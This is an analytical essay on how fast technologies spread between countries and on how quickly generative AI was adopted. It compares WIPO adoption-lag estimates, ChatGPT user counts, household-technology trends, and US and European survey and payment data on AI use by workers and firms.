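Across all 31 technologies, the correlation between WIPO's average lag and its average intensity is practically zero, at about 0.02. Without the three mobile networks it is about 0.28, meaning that technologies with longer lags tended to have smaller gaps in use. With only 28 technologies and a different set of countries behind each average, this correlation is too weak to establish that slow arrival leads to deeper use. But a forecaster who knew only that a technology had arrived quickly would have learned almost nothing from this history about how heavily countries would go on to use it.

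The averages also understate how far behind poorer countries are, because they include rich countries, whose gap is zero by definition. When WIPO separates the two groups, the typical intensity in developing economies is 44% of the rich-country level, rather than the 53% it gives using the combined average. The percentages in the table have the same flaw.

Comin and Mestieri argue that how intensively countries use technologies has mattered more for incomes over the past century than how late they adopt them. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. A growth model using their estimated trends in lags and intensity produced about three quarters of that increase. Differences in lags accounted for a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, when technologies had yet to reach many countries. In the twentieth century,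 differences in intensity accounted for the divergence.

This result depends on the model's assumption that lighter use of technology makes a country poorer. Comin and Mestieri adjust for the effect of income on demand, but no such adjustment can fully rule out that some countries used less technology because they were poor. They also do not try to explain why intensity of use diverged. Even so, their estimates are the closest historical test of whether early uptake leads to economic change, and they suggest that countries can close the gap in when technologies arrive while the income gap keeps widening.

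### Where the estimates are weak

WIPO kept 1,275 of its 2,233 estimates (57%). It discarded those that were statistically imprecise and those that dated a country's adoption of a technology more than ten years before its invention. Comin and Hobijn, who kept about two thirds of theirs, give three reasons why estimates fail. Some records are too noisy to show the curve's bend. In some African countries, decolonisation or civil war disrupted adoption so badly that the curve bends the wrong way. Other records begin long after the technology arrived, when the curve is already nearly straight. The missing estimates are therefore not a random sample, and Comin and Hobijn suspect that they include many of the longest lags, those of old technologies in poor countries.

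The ten-year allowance is also generous for recent technologies. A tenth of WIPO's usable 4G estimates date a country's adoption to about a year or more before the first 4G network launched anywhere. An error of a few years hardly matters for spindles, but it is as large as the entire adoption lag for 4G.

Another problem is that the 2G, 3G and 4G figures count everyone who lives within range of a network, including people without phones. The 4G intensity of 135% therefore means that poorer countries have built a great deal of coverage. It is not evidence that their firms use mobile data more heavily than firms in rich countries. All of WIPO's evidence that the gap in use is now closing comes from these three series. The intensity for mobile phones, which CHAT measures by the number of users, is 43%.

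WIPO's finding that adoption lags have fallen much faster since 1990, by 5.7% for each later year of invention, rests on the same three networks. These are a favourable case because each new generation could reuse many of its predecessor's masts. For rich countries alone, the estimated fall is 7% a year, but it comes from only 12 observations, and WIPO advises caution. The working paper's abstract doesn't help, because its average lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000 doesn't match its tables. The only two such technologies in the tables are 3G, at 7 years, and 4G, at 2 years.

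WIPO's starting dates are also inconsistent. It dates solar power from a cell that Bell Labs made in 1954 and electric cars from a prototype that General Motors showed in 1973, but it dates 3G and 4G from their commercial launches in Japan and Norway. Years of development therefore count towards the lag for solar power but not for 4G, which makes the long-run acceleration look steeper than it was. Solar power took 29 years to get from prototype to market in Germany, according to International Energy Agency figures reproduced in WIPO's executive summary.

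The same choice affects generative AI, the newest technology on the executive summary's chart of adoption lags and the one with the shortest lag. It is not among the 31 technologies in the working paper, and nobody could yet estimate its lag from the bend in its adoption curve. The chart measures the lag from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, but Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. Measured from then, generative AI took a little over five years to reach the world's users, close to the internet's six. The executive summary's chart of intensity does not include generative AI.

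Finally, the data compare countries, not firms. CHAT records how much electricity a country generates, but not whether its factories had rearranged their work around electric motors. Even a count of machines within an industry doesn't show how many each worker runs. Comin and Hobijn cite 1987 work by the economic historian Gregory Clark, who found that differences in textile productivity between countries were due to how many spindles each worker operated. A country could own plenty of spindles and still produce little per worker, so the high intensity figure for spindles does not mean that poorer countries caught up in output per worker.

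### Fast uptake at home, slow growth at work

Smartphones provide a more direct test of whether a consumer technology's popularity predicts productivity growth. Apple released the first iPhone in 2007, and within about a decade most American adults owned a smartphone. Growth in American labour productivity had slowed in the mid-2000s, and in the decade after the iPhone's release it stayed at roughly half its pace of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

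Earlier household goods followed a similar pattern. WIPO describes a study of 31 electrical products that reached American homes between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the century, a new product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation. By the 1980s, that time had roughly halved. Households bought microwave ovens and video recorders faster than they had bought refrigerators, during a productivity slowdown that lasted from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s.

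Kenny and Yang (2022), in *Technology and Development*, found the same split between countries. They extended many of the CHAT series to 2020 and sorted technologies by whether people mainly consume them or use them to produce other things. Mobile phones, which they class as a consumption technology, were used almost nowhere in 1980, but by 2020 there was more than one subscription per person. The poorest fifth of countries then had 64% as many subscriptions per person as the richest fifth.

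Electricity, which mostly powers industry, farming and commercial services, shows no such catching up. The poorest fifth of countries used 2.7% as much power per head as the richest fifth in 1970, and 2.5% in 2010. The ratio for tractors per hectare fell from 4.6% in 1960 to 2.5% in 2010, though only 42 countries had data. Some production technologies did converge, including fertiliser, but Kenny and Yang conclude that convergence was slower and less complete than for consumer goods. They do not think poor countries need to catch up in every production technology to catch up in income, since a country needs to be near the frontier only in what it produces.

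Kenny and Yang also suggest that popular consumer technologies leave little trace in economic statistics partly because price data capture their benefits poorly. A phone that replaces a camera, a map and a torch may improve its owner's life without adding much to measured income. Some of the missing productivity gains may therefore exist but go unmeasured. Such gains would benefit consumers, but they would not mean that firms had reorganised.

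The smartphone example does not prove that fast uptake has no effect on productivity, because the slowdown in productivity growth began before smartphones existed and growth might have been even slower without them. People also bought smartphones largely for their private lives, whereas many Americans already use generative AI for work. AI is therefore more likely than smartphones to change how firms operate, though the speed of its uptake adds little to the case.

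## How fast people took up generative AI

The best-known evidence of fast uptake is the claim that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. It comes from a research note that the Swiss bank UBS published on 1 February 2023. The note estimated that 100 million people had used ChatGPT in January, as Reuters reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). UBS cited data from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic, showing an average of about 13 million visitors a day in January, more than double the December level.

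Estimating monthly users from daily visitors requires an assumption about how often people return. Thirteen million visitors a day for 31 days makes about 400 million daily visits. That total could come from 100 million people visiting on four days each, 50 million on eight days, or 200 million on two. UBS's figure was therefore an outside estimate with a wide margin of error in both directions, and it counted someone who tried the chatbot once in January and never went back the same as a regular user.

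OpenAI said in August 2024 that ChatGPT had more than 200 million weekly users, twice as many as in November 2023, according to Willison (2024), a blogger on language models. That implies about 100 million weekly users one year after the launch. This figure is compatible with the monthly estimate for January 2023, since a monthly count is always at least as large as a weekly one, but it does not confirm that estimate.

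Few products have grown as fast. TikTok took about nine months after its global launch to reach 100 million users, and Instagram took two and a half years, according to Sensor Tower data cited by Reuters. Epoch AI found only two plausible exceptions, the mobile game Pokémon Go and Meta's social network Threads. People could join Threads with their existing Instagram accounts, which gave it an unusual advantage.

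### What Americans told the survey-takers

Surveys avoid having to estimate the number of users from the number of visits. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports nationally representative American surveys about use at work and at home. In late 2024, two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 45% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Among those with jobs, 27% had used it for work in the previous week, 10% every workday and 17% only on some days.

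They also estimated that AI assisted between 1% and 7% of all work hours, double the 0.5% to 3.5% that Narayanan and Kapoor quote from an earlier draft. The higher estimate weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's point about light use, but the point still holds because even at the top of the new range, 93% of work hours did not involve AI.

Bick, Blandin and Deming compared the uptake of generative AI with that of older technologies at the same number of years after each one's first mass-market product. People took up generative AI at work faster than they had taken up the personal computer. Counting use at home as well, generative AI had a wider lead over both the PC and the internet. The smaller lead at work matters more for predicting economic change.

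### When the clock starts

Like WIPO's adoption lags, this comparison depends on the start date chosen for each technology. IBM launched its PC in 1981, but WIPO dates the personal computer from 1973. The American internet opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995, but WIPO dates the internet from 1983. Generative AI could be dated from ChatGPT in 2022 or from the transformer in 2017.

The table uses both kinds of date. Its figures for the older technologies come from surveys, which found that about a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984 and about half of American adults were online in 2000.

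| Technology | Level of use | Years since invention | Years since first mass-market product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers at work | About 25% of workers, 1984 | 11 | 3 |
| Generative AI at work | 27% of workers, late 2024 | 7 | 2 |
| Internet | About 50% of adults, 2000 | 17 | 5 |
| Generative AI, all uses | 45% of ages 18 to 64, late 2024 | 7 | 2 |

Generative AI is faster in both columns, so the finding holds under either rule for when to start counting, as long as the same rule applies to every technology. Mixing the rules reverses it, because generative AI's seven years from the transformer is longer than the internet's five years from 1995 and more than twice the PC's three years from 1981. When the count starts from a mass-market product, generative AI's lead at work is only one year, a small margin given that the two surveys asked different questions forty years apart.

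Epoch AI considers a similar objection, that the relevant technology might be GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, or even language models in general, which are decades old. It replies that models before about 2020 were far less useful, and that counting from GPT-3 adds only two years.

Popular comparisons of how fast products spread often don't explain their starting dates. When ChatGPT passed a billion users in July 2026, CTV News carried a report that Facebook had taken six years to reach the same mark. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* counts from each product's launch day and gives Facebook's time as eight and a half years. The difference roughly matches the time between Facebook's launch at Harvard in February 2004 and its opening to the general public in September 2006. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and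 cell phones* (2026) states that AI gained as many users in two years as mobile phones did in eight, but the polling firm's survey ran until January 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT came out.

### Growth since 2024

By May 2026, 62% of Americans were using generative AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Nearly 90% of these users (roughly 55% of everyone surveyed) reported using it every week, but only about a quarter (roughly 15% of everyone surveyed) used it daily.

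If the 45% and 62% figures measure the same thing, growth has slowed. Usage rose by almost two percentage points a month in ChatGPT's first two years and by about one point a month in the following year and a half. Adoption may have passed the midpoint of an S-curve, or the slowdown may be temporary.

Other surveys give quite different levels, especially for frequent use. Verasight found that 64% of American adults had used AI tools in the past month, close to the Stanford figure, but 26% used them daily. Its question covered AI tools in general, which may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) contains an even larger discrepancy. In one set of polls, 39% of American registered voters said in November 2025 that they used AI tools at least once or twice a week. In Epoch's own poll, 60% of men and 54% of women had used at least one AI tool in the past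 week. People who have used AI in the past week may not think of themselves as weekly users.

In the first set of polls, American use rose only slightly in the second half of 2025, from 36.5% in early summer to 37.0% in late summer and 38.9% in November. Surveys of use at work disagree on whether it is rising or falling. The Stanford lab reports that one by Hartley and colleagues shows a fall, while those by Gallup and by Bick, Blandin and Deming show work use still rising towards 50%. All of these surveys rely on what people recall and recognise as AI, so they can miss AI that runs inside other software.

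Much of the growth in use now comes from outside rich countries. By mid-2025, 30% of internet users in high-income countries were already using ChatGPT weekly, which left less room to grow. Epoch reports that India had more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States by the end of that year. OpenAI finds that relative growth since July 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia, and more than half of active users now write to ChatGPT mainly in a language other than English.

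OpenAI's latest total is 1.2 billion weekly users, which it reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) in September 2026 and repeated at a press briefing in early December. In its usage data, OpenAI defines a weekly user as anyone who has sent at least one message in the past seven days.

Growth to 1.2 billion was uneven. ChatGPT gained roughly 50 million weekly users a month in the first half of 2025 and was near 800 million by August. Over the next six months it added fewer than 20 million a month, reaching about 900 million. Even OpenAI, which has the best data on ChatGPT's adoption, could not forecast it accurately a year ahead. The company had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025 and got there about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

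### Epoch's test against household technologies

Epoch AI also tested whether people took up ChatGPT unusually fast compared with earlier household technologies. Using a chart of the share of American households that had electricity, a telephone, a microwave oven and other technologies over the twentieth century, it measured how long each technology took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households. It then fitted a trend line to the times for each level and extended the lines to 2022.

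The trends predicted that a technology launched in 2022 would reach 10% after about 8 years, 30% after about 10.5, 50% after about 12 and 70% after about 13. Weekly ChatGPT users reached 10% of the American population in just under 2 years and 30% about six months later.

OpenAI does not regularly publish American user numbers, so Epoch estimated them by multiplying ChatGPT's worldwide users by the American share of visits to its website. For daily use in March 2025, it assigned 15.7% of 160 million users to the United States and divided by a population of 340 million, which gives 7.4%. The method assumes that Americans visit as often as other users do, and it overstates their number if they visit more often. Epoch's poll in late 2025 is reassuring, because about 35% of registered voters had used ChatGPT in the past week.

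Epoch's comparison counts individuals for ChatGPT but households for products such as television. One television counts for everyone in a home, so a household share is usually higher than the share of people who would have bought the product for themselves. If 30% of adults used ChatGPT and partners' habits were unrelated, 51% of two-adult households would contain at least one user. Partners tend to have similar habits, so the true figure would probably lie between 30% and 51%. Converting ChatGPT's figures to households would therefore make its uptake look even faster, which means the comparison understates its lead.

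The two measures also define adoption differently, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Households on the chart had bought an appliance or paid for a connection, while people in ChatGPT's 30% had sent a message that week, usually for free. The figures can't be adjusted to make them comparable, because nobody recorded, for example, how many households in 1950 would have used a television if they could have had one free for a week.

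Epoch also based its trend lines only on technologies that reached all four levels. This excluded the internet, because the data ended in 2005, before 70% of households had it. Epoch says that this does not substantially change its conclusions, but accepts that notable consumer electronics may not be the right group to compare with a chatbot.

The trend lines show that later technologies reached 70% of households much faster, in about 17 years in 2000 compared with 40 in 1900. But the time to reach the first 10% did not fall. Adoption sped up only after that, as infrastructure and incomes made it easier for the majority to follow. ChatGPT's speed advantage over earlier technologies, by contrast, has so far been largest at the start.

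Generative AI's early lead in speed of uptake seems to have disappeared once use was widespread. By Epoch's trend lines, a technology would take about a year to go from 45% to 62%, but generative AI took about a year and a half in the American surveys. The comparison is rough because those surveys count individuals, and perhaps not in quite the same way at both dates. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a record start leads to a record pace later.

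### Easy to start, easy to stop

ChatGPT spread quickly largely because people could try it for free, without a new device, installation or training. The IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981, not including a printer, and buyers had to learn how to use it.

In Verasight's survey, 22% of American adults never used AI tools and another 15% used them less than once a month. Almost half of non-users had found no use for AI, and 37% did not trust it. Only 3% cited cost, so a lower price would bring in few of them.

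The same low cost makes the number of users weak evidence of commitment. Someone who paid $1,500 for a computer expected at least that much benefit from it, while someone who opens a free chatbot need only expect a benefit worth a few minutes. The user count therefore shows how many people gain something from AI, but not how large the typical gain is.

Payment data add a little more information. The table's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports that Epoch AI collected. Those for 2026 come from OpenAI's announcements, as reported in eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) and Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

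| Date | Users | Paying subscribers | Share paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 110 million | 6 million | 5.5% |
| December 2024 | 350 million | 16 million | 4.6% |
| April 2025 | 500 million | 20 million | 4.0% |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 50 million (consumer plans only) | 5.6% |
| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million (including business plans) | 8.3% |

The paying share fell while large numbers of free users joined, then recovered. Business plans account for an unknown part of the jump in 2026, so consumers' willingness to pay has risen less than the last two rows suggest. Even so, more than 100 million people now have a ChatGPT plan that they or their employers pay for. Since early 2025 that number has grown about as fast as total use, or faster. About eleven in twelve weekly users still have no paid plan.

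People can depend on a product they don't pay for. Hardly anyone pays for a search engine, but many people would struggle to work without one. How often and how long people use AI is better evidence of its importance to them than whether they pay, and that evidence is mixed. According to Epoch AI, the average ChatGPT user spent 17 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, only about 6% more than in March. Over the same months, average daily use of Gemini, Google's rival chatbot, more than doubled to about 11 minutes.

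Most people also use chatbots for tasks they could easily do another way. In Epoch's poll, 58% of AI users had used it in the past week to look up information, 32% for help with writing and 18% for technical tasks. Verasight found that 21% of current users had replaced at least one task they used to do themselves. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes a large OpenAI study of conversations, which found a shift away from work and towards personal matters.

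Some people counted as users never chose to use AI. Meta claims a billion monthly users for Meta AI, the assistant it built into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Epoch questions how many of them sought it out, since an accidental tap could count as use. As companies add AI to products that people already use, the number of users will become an even worse measure of how much people want it.

Growth after the first two months is stronger evidence of lasting use. Weekly use of ChatGPT has grown about twelvefold since November 2023, which could not have happened if most people had tried it once and left. In Epoch's poll, about 34% of Americans over 65 had used an AI service in the past week, roughly the share of that age group that was online in 2007, twelve years after the internet opened to commercial traffic.

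People are more attached to chatbots in general than to any particular one. Between August and November 2025, Gemini's monthly users grew by about 30% and ChatGPT's by 5%. Users can switch by opening another website, and they lose little beyond their saved conversations. Switching would be much harder for a firm that has connected a model to its customer records and trained its staff to use it.

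## From individual use to firm adoption

AI enters firms by two routes. It can come from the bottom up, when employees bring tools they already use. For example, a sales assistant who plans holidays with a chatbot might start drafting quotes with it, perhaps without telling anyone. It can also come from the top down, when managers choose a system, pay for it and tell staff to use it, as an insurer does when it licenses software to sort claims. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, covers both routes.

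Consumer uptake should mostly speed up the bottom-up route, because the sales assistant needs no budget and already knows what the chatbot does well. The cost of fitting a system to a firm slows the top-down route, and consumer uptake does much less to reduce that cost.

Use at home and use at work go together. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked the same questions of workers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. Across the seven countries, the correlation between using generative AI outside work and using it for work was 0.91. On average, 51% of workers used it outside work and 34% used it for their jobs. But countries differed more in use at work, so something in the workplace widens the gap. American workers were 11% to 41% more likely than workers in the European countries to use AI outside work, and 18%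 to 68% more likely to use it for their jobs.

Firms often do not count their employees' use of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that in the Census Bureau's survey from the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but workers used it for work tasks in 23% of firms. So at least a fifth of the firms where workers used AI did not report using it themselves. Part of this difference may arise because the two questions covered different periods.

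Weighted by employment, the 23% becomes 41%, so 41% of employees worked at firms where somebody used AI for work. At about the same time, 41% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of American adults, said they used generative AI for their jobs. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone at those firms used it, which is implausible. Either many people who fill in the Census form do not know whether their colleagues use AI, or people who take online surveys use AI more than other workers.

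### Five measures, from 18% to nearly 90%

The Census Bureau's figure of 18% for the end of 2025 is at the low end of published adoption rates for American firms. The highest well-known figure comes from McKinsey's global survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), in which nearly nine in ten respondents say their organisations regularly use AI in at least one business function. Rates from Ramp's payment data fall in between, as do those from two surveys that Allen compares with the Census figure: the Real-Time Population Survey and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions senior executives.

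| Measure | Who provides the data | What counts | Weighting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | About 20,000 businesses per round | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | Every firm counts equally | 18% (December 2025) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Adults aged 18 to 64 | Using generative AI for one's job | Every worker counts equally | 41% (November 2025) |
| Ramp | Payment records of more than 85,000 customers | Any payment for an AI product that month | Every customer counts equally | 55.9% (September 2026) |
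| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | The firm's use of AI | Firms count by number of employees | 78% (November 2025) |
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function of the respondent's organisation | Countries count by share of world GDP | Nearly 90% (mid-2026) |

The way a survey weights firms can, on its own, greatly change its estimate of AI adoption. Allen reports that American firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms but provide 56.2% of jobs. If all of them used AI and no smaller firm did, measured adoption would be about 1% if every firm counted equally and 56% if firms were weighted by number of employees.

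Allen thinks differences in samples and units of analysis are probably the main reason the estimates diverge. But weighting the Census Bureau's 18% by employment raises it only to 32%, still 46 points below the executives' 78%.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) argue in *Firm Data on AI* for another possible explanation, that executives know more about their firms. About a tenth of Census respondents do answer "do not know" to the AI question. But Bick and colleagues point to a German comparison that weakens this explanation. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, directs its survey to whoever is in charge of a firm's IT, who should know whether the firm uses AI. It still found that only 26% of German firms did, against 65% in the executive survey. Bick and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the executives' high figures. The American sample seems to contain too many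 large firms, and executives are asked about their own AI use before their firm's, which may lead them to confuse the two.

Payment data do not depend on anyone's memory or knowledge, but they miss free tools and work done on personal accounts, and they include subscriptions that nobody uses. Ramp's customers are also unusual. The company says they are typically larger than the average American firm, grow faster and adopt technology sooner. Software startups make up less than 10% of them, so the mix of industries is not the main problem. Ramp's rates are also higher than the U.S. Census Bureau's within industries. In September 2026, 73.7% of Ramp's finance and insurance customers and 49.9% of its retailers paid for AI. In May, the Census Bureau found that 33.9% of finance and insurance firms and about 14% of retailers used it. The national Census rate rose by only about four points between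 the two dates, so the difference in timing probably explains little of the gap.

Ramp's and the Census Bureau's measures of AI adoption are much closer on growth than on level. In spring 2026, Ramp compared its own figure of 50.4% with the government's 18.9%. By September the figures were 55.9% and 23.8%, rises of 5.5 and 4.9 points. A change in Ramp's method in June probably explains some of its rise.

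McKinsey surveyed yet another population. Benaich notes that 36% of its respondents work at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. The closest group in the Census data is very large firms in information, professional services and finance, of which 50% to 60% use AI. Firm size and industry therefore explain a good part of the gap between 18% and nearly 90%. Some of the rest may arise because people at organisations keen on AI are probably more likely to complete a questionnaire about it.

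Allen recommends the Census figure for the share of businesses that use AI, the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers who do, and the executive survey as an upper limit on how many workers have access to AI at work. The Census survey is the best of these for following firms over time because it runs every two weeks and includes the smallest employers, although the Census Bureau has changed its AI question twice.

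### Two breaks in the Census series

The Census Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys each group every twelve weeks. The response rate was around 10% in winter 2025–26, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The Bureau first asked about AI in September 2023, when 3.7% of firms said they had used it in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the share was about 10%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026).

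The first reading after the Census Bureau broadened the question to any business function, in November 2025, was 17.3%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of every reading since the change by the consultancy Kent Applied. The Bureau collected no data during the federal government shutdown from 1 October to 13 November, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, so the series has a gap just before the new wording begins.

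Nearly all of the jump came from the new wording. Adoption under the old question had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, or about a third of a point a month. At that pace, it would have risen by less than one point in the roughly two months between the last old reading and the first new one, but the measured rate rose by about seven.

Statisticians cannot correct for the break by multiplying all the old figures by the same number, because the new wording affected industries differently. Allen's figures imply that it raised the reported rate from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing. Manufacturers probably use AI more in their offices than on their production lines, so the old question missed a larger share of their use.

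Bick and colleagues argue that the new question still misses a lot of AI use. In Europe, five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. If the same ratio held in America, the production figure for early 2025 would imply that 34% of firms used AI for any purpose, twice the share the Census Bureau found that November. A gap remains even after excluding firms with fewer than ten employees, as Eurostat does. One reason may be that Eurostat lists specific technologies, such as speech recognition and image generation, which could remind respondents of uses they would otherwise forget.

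The 34% may be too high, though, because American and European firms may have understood "production" differently. An American accounting firm that used a chatbot to draft a client letter could reasonably have counted that as producing a service and answered yes to the old question. If many firms did this, the old American figure already included some of the use that European firms report separately.

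Since the new wording began, the rate has risen from 17.3% to 24.6%, in the survey covering the two weeks to 4 October 2026. It rose 2.5 points in the first 22 weeks and 4.8 in the next 24. Over the whole period, the proportional increase was roughly 49% a year, compared with 68% in the last year of the old question.

On 19 October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining in brackets that this used to be called artificial intelligence. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traces the change to an executive order. The Bureau also replaced its examples, which now include forecasting, pricing and customer service. The first two readings after the change were 24.2% and 25.0%. The initial dip of 0.4 points is ordinary for this survey, in which the rate fell by 1.4 points in one fortnight early in 2026. The new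 term seems to have made little difference, although the unfamiliar name could have lowered the rate while the longer list of examples raised it.

AI use has grown strongly among large firms since November 2025. Willison averaged six successive surveys and found that about 30% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI in February 2026 and 40.7% in October. Among small firms, the October rate was higher for those with one to four employees (23.3%) than for those with five to nine (21.1%) or ten to nineteen (22.1%). In the very smallest firms, individual use and firm adoption are almost the same, because the owner who likes using a chatbot at home also decides whether the business will use one.

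### Why American workers use AI more than European workers

In surveys by Bick and colleagues, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, compared with 32% across the six European countries. The US lead is larger when measured by time. American workers spent 5.2% of all work hours using AI, roughly twice the share in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. Price does not explain the gap, because subscriptions cost about the same in the US and Europe and the free versions are available everywhere.

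Differences in workers, jobs and firms explain part of the gap in AI use between the United States and Europe. To measure this part, Bick and colleagues multiply each difference by how much that characteristic matters for AI use in the United States. For example, if the share of workers with degrees were 10 percentage points higher in the United States, and American graduates were 25 points more likely to use AI than other American workers, education would account for 2.5 points of the gap. Education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size account for 55% of the average gap. They account for all of Sweden's gap, but British workers would use AI even less if the United Kingdom had the American mix of people and firms.

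Much of the rest is linked to how firms manage their staff. Bick and colleagues asked workers whether their employer rewards good performance, promotes people for it and acts when someone performs badly. Workers whose employer scored one standard deviation higher on these questions were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. The link disappears once the analysis accounts for whether the employer encourages AI use, provides AI tools and offers training. Firms that manage performance closely therefore seem to have more AI users mainly because they promote AI directly, rather than because ambitious workers find AI for themselves when their pay depends on results.

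Employer encouragement had the strongest link with AI use. Among workers who had received neither tools nor training, 47% used AI if their employer encouraged it and 10% if it did not. Among workers who had received only tools, 21% used AI. Training made no difference once the analysis included encouragement and tools. In the United States, 42% of employees had both encouragement and tools, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy. Bick and colleagues find that encouragement, together with worker and firm characteristics, accounts for more than 95% of the gap in AI use between the United States and five of the six European countries, and 67% of the gap with the United Kingdom.

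These results probably overstate the effect of encouragement. Workers who already use AI are more likely to notice and remember a memo about it, and managers may start to encourage AI after seeing their staff use it. Bick and colleagues say their evidence is correlational.

The 10% figure is more informative about consumer uptake because it describes workers without employer support, whose use of AI at work comes closest to purely bottom-up adoption. About 44% of American employees have no such support. If one in ten of them uses AI for work, they account for only about 4 of the 43 percentage points of American use. In Italy, where 70% of employees have no support, the same calculation gives about 7 of 26 points. Some of these workers have jobs in which a chatbot is of little use, and some may not use one at home either. But half of all workers use AI in their own time, so one in ten is a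 low rate. People's habits at home do not seem to carry over to work very often unless their employer supports it.

### Does individual use predict firm adoption?

One test of the link is whether countries where more individuals use AI also have more firms that use it. The table combines the worker surveys with Eurostat's survey of firms with at least ten employees, both from *Mind the Gap*. Where the table gives a rank among the seven countries instead of a percentage, the rate lies between Italy's and the United Kingdom's.

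| Country | Workers using generative AI for their jobs, early 2026 | Share of all work hours spent using it | Firms using AI for any purpose, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43% | 5.2% | 34% (projection) |
| United Kingdom | 36% | About 2.6% | No comparable figure |
| Sweden | 3rd or 4th | About 2.6% | More than 35% |
| Netherlands | 3rd or 4th | About 2.6% | About 34% |
| Germany | 5th or 6th | Under 1.8% | 26% |
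| France | 5th or 6th | Under 1.8% | Much lower than Germany |
| Italy | 26% | Under 1.8% | Much lower than Germany |

The British government surveys firms separately, most recently in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026).

Individual and firm adoption of AI are clearly correlated across countries. Across the five EU countries in the table, the correlation between worker use and firm adoption is 0.99, but with only five countries that could be chance. Across the 33 countries in Eurostat's own surveys of households and firms, the correlation is 0.73, so individual use accounts for a little over half of the variation in firm adoption.

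Knowing how many workers use AI only modestly improves forecasts of firm adoption. National firm adoption rates in 2025 had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so guessing the average for every country would typically produce an error of about 10 points. Adding that information would reduce the error to about 7 points.

The United States fits the pattern only if the projected firm adoption rate of 34% is right. If the Census Bureau's figure of 17% is used instead, the country has the highest worker use of the seven but lower firm adoption than the EU average of 20%.

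The correlation also does not show that individual use came first. Eurostat's measure of individual use includes people who used generative AI for work, so it partly overlaps with firm adoption. A better test would compare private use in one year with firm adoption a year or two later. Eurostat first asked individuals about generative AI in 2025, so this test is not yet possible with European data.

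Eurostat's firm data go back further, and they suggest that consumer chatbots had little to do with which countries lead. The ranking of countries by firm adoption has been stable since 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, with a rank correlation above 0.8 between any two surveys. Firm adoption in 2021 therefore predicts the 2025 ranking at least as well as workers' current use of generative AI does. Richer countries tend to have higher firm adoption, and their wealth may also encourage individual use.

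Consumer chatbots may have had more to do with when firm adoption took off. About 8% of EU firms used AI in 2021, and the share was much the same in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. It then rose to 14% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, though some of the 2025 rise may reflect a new category Eurostat added for tools that generate images, video and sound. The timing fits the idea that employees and managers who had tried a chatbot brought AI into their firms, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that better products became available to consumers and firms at the same time.

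Country averages also cannot show whether the firms that adopt AI are the ones whose employees use it at home. Surveys of individuals disagree about some countries, so a country's position can depend on which survey a researcher uses. In Italy, Eurostat's figure for work use is 12.5 points lower than that of Bick and colleagues, and in Germany it is 9.9 points lower.

Firm adoption is very uneven across Europe. In early 2025, more than 35% of firms used AI in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, but fewer than 10% did in Greece, Poland and Romania. The standard deviation between countries doubled from 4.9 percentage points in 2021 to 10 in 2025. Problems caused by firms' use of AI will therefore probably appear in Denmark before Romania, so Romanian regulators may be able to learn from Danish mistakes, whereas they had no foreign precedent to copy for ChatGPT.

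## How deeply adopting firms build AI into their work

Adoption rates do not show how many Danish or Romanian firms have rebuilt a core process around AI, or how long the rebuilding takes.

### From purchase to integration

A plumbing parts wholesaler that wants AI to handle its customers' emailed orders can buy a subscription in an afternoon, but building the AI into its order process takes much longer.

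The wholesaler first has to find out where AI would help. If its clerks spend ten minutes typing in an order that then waits a day for a van, faster typing would make the clerks happier but make no difference to customers. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their AI as Normal Technology newsletter that they repeatedly see AI speed up steps that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation or some other outside constraint holds up the rest.

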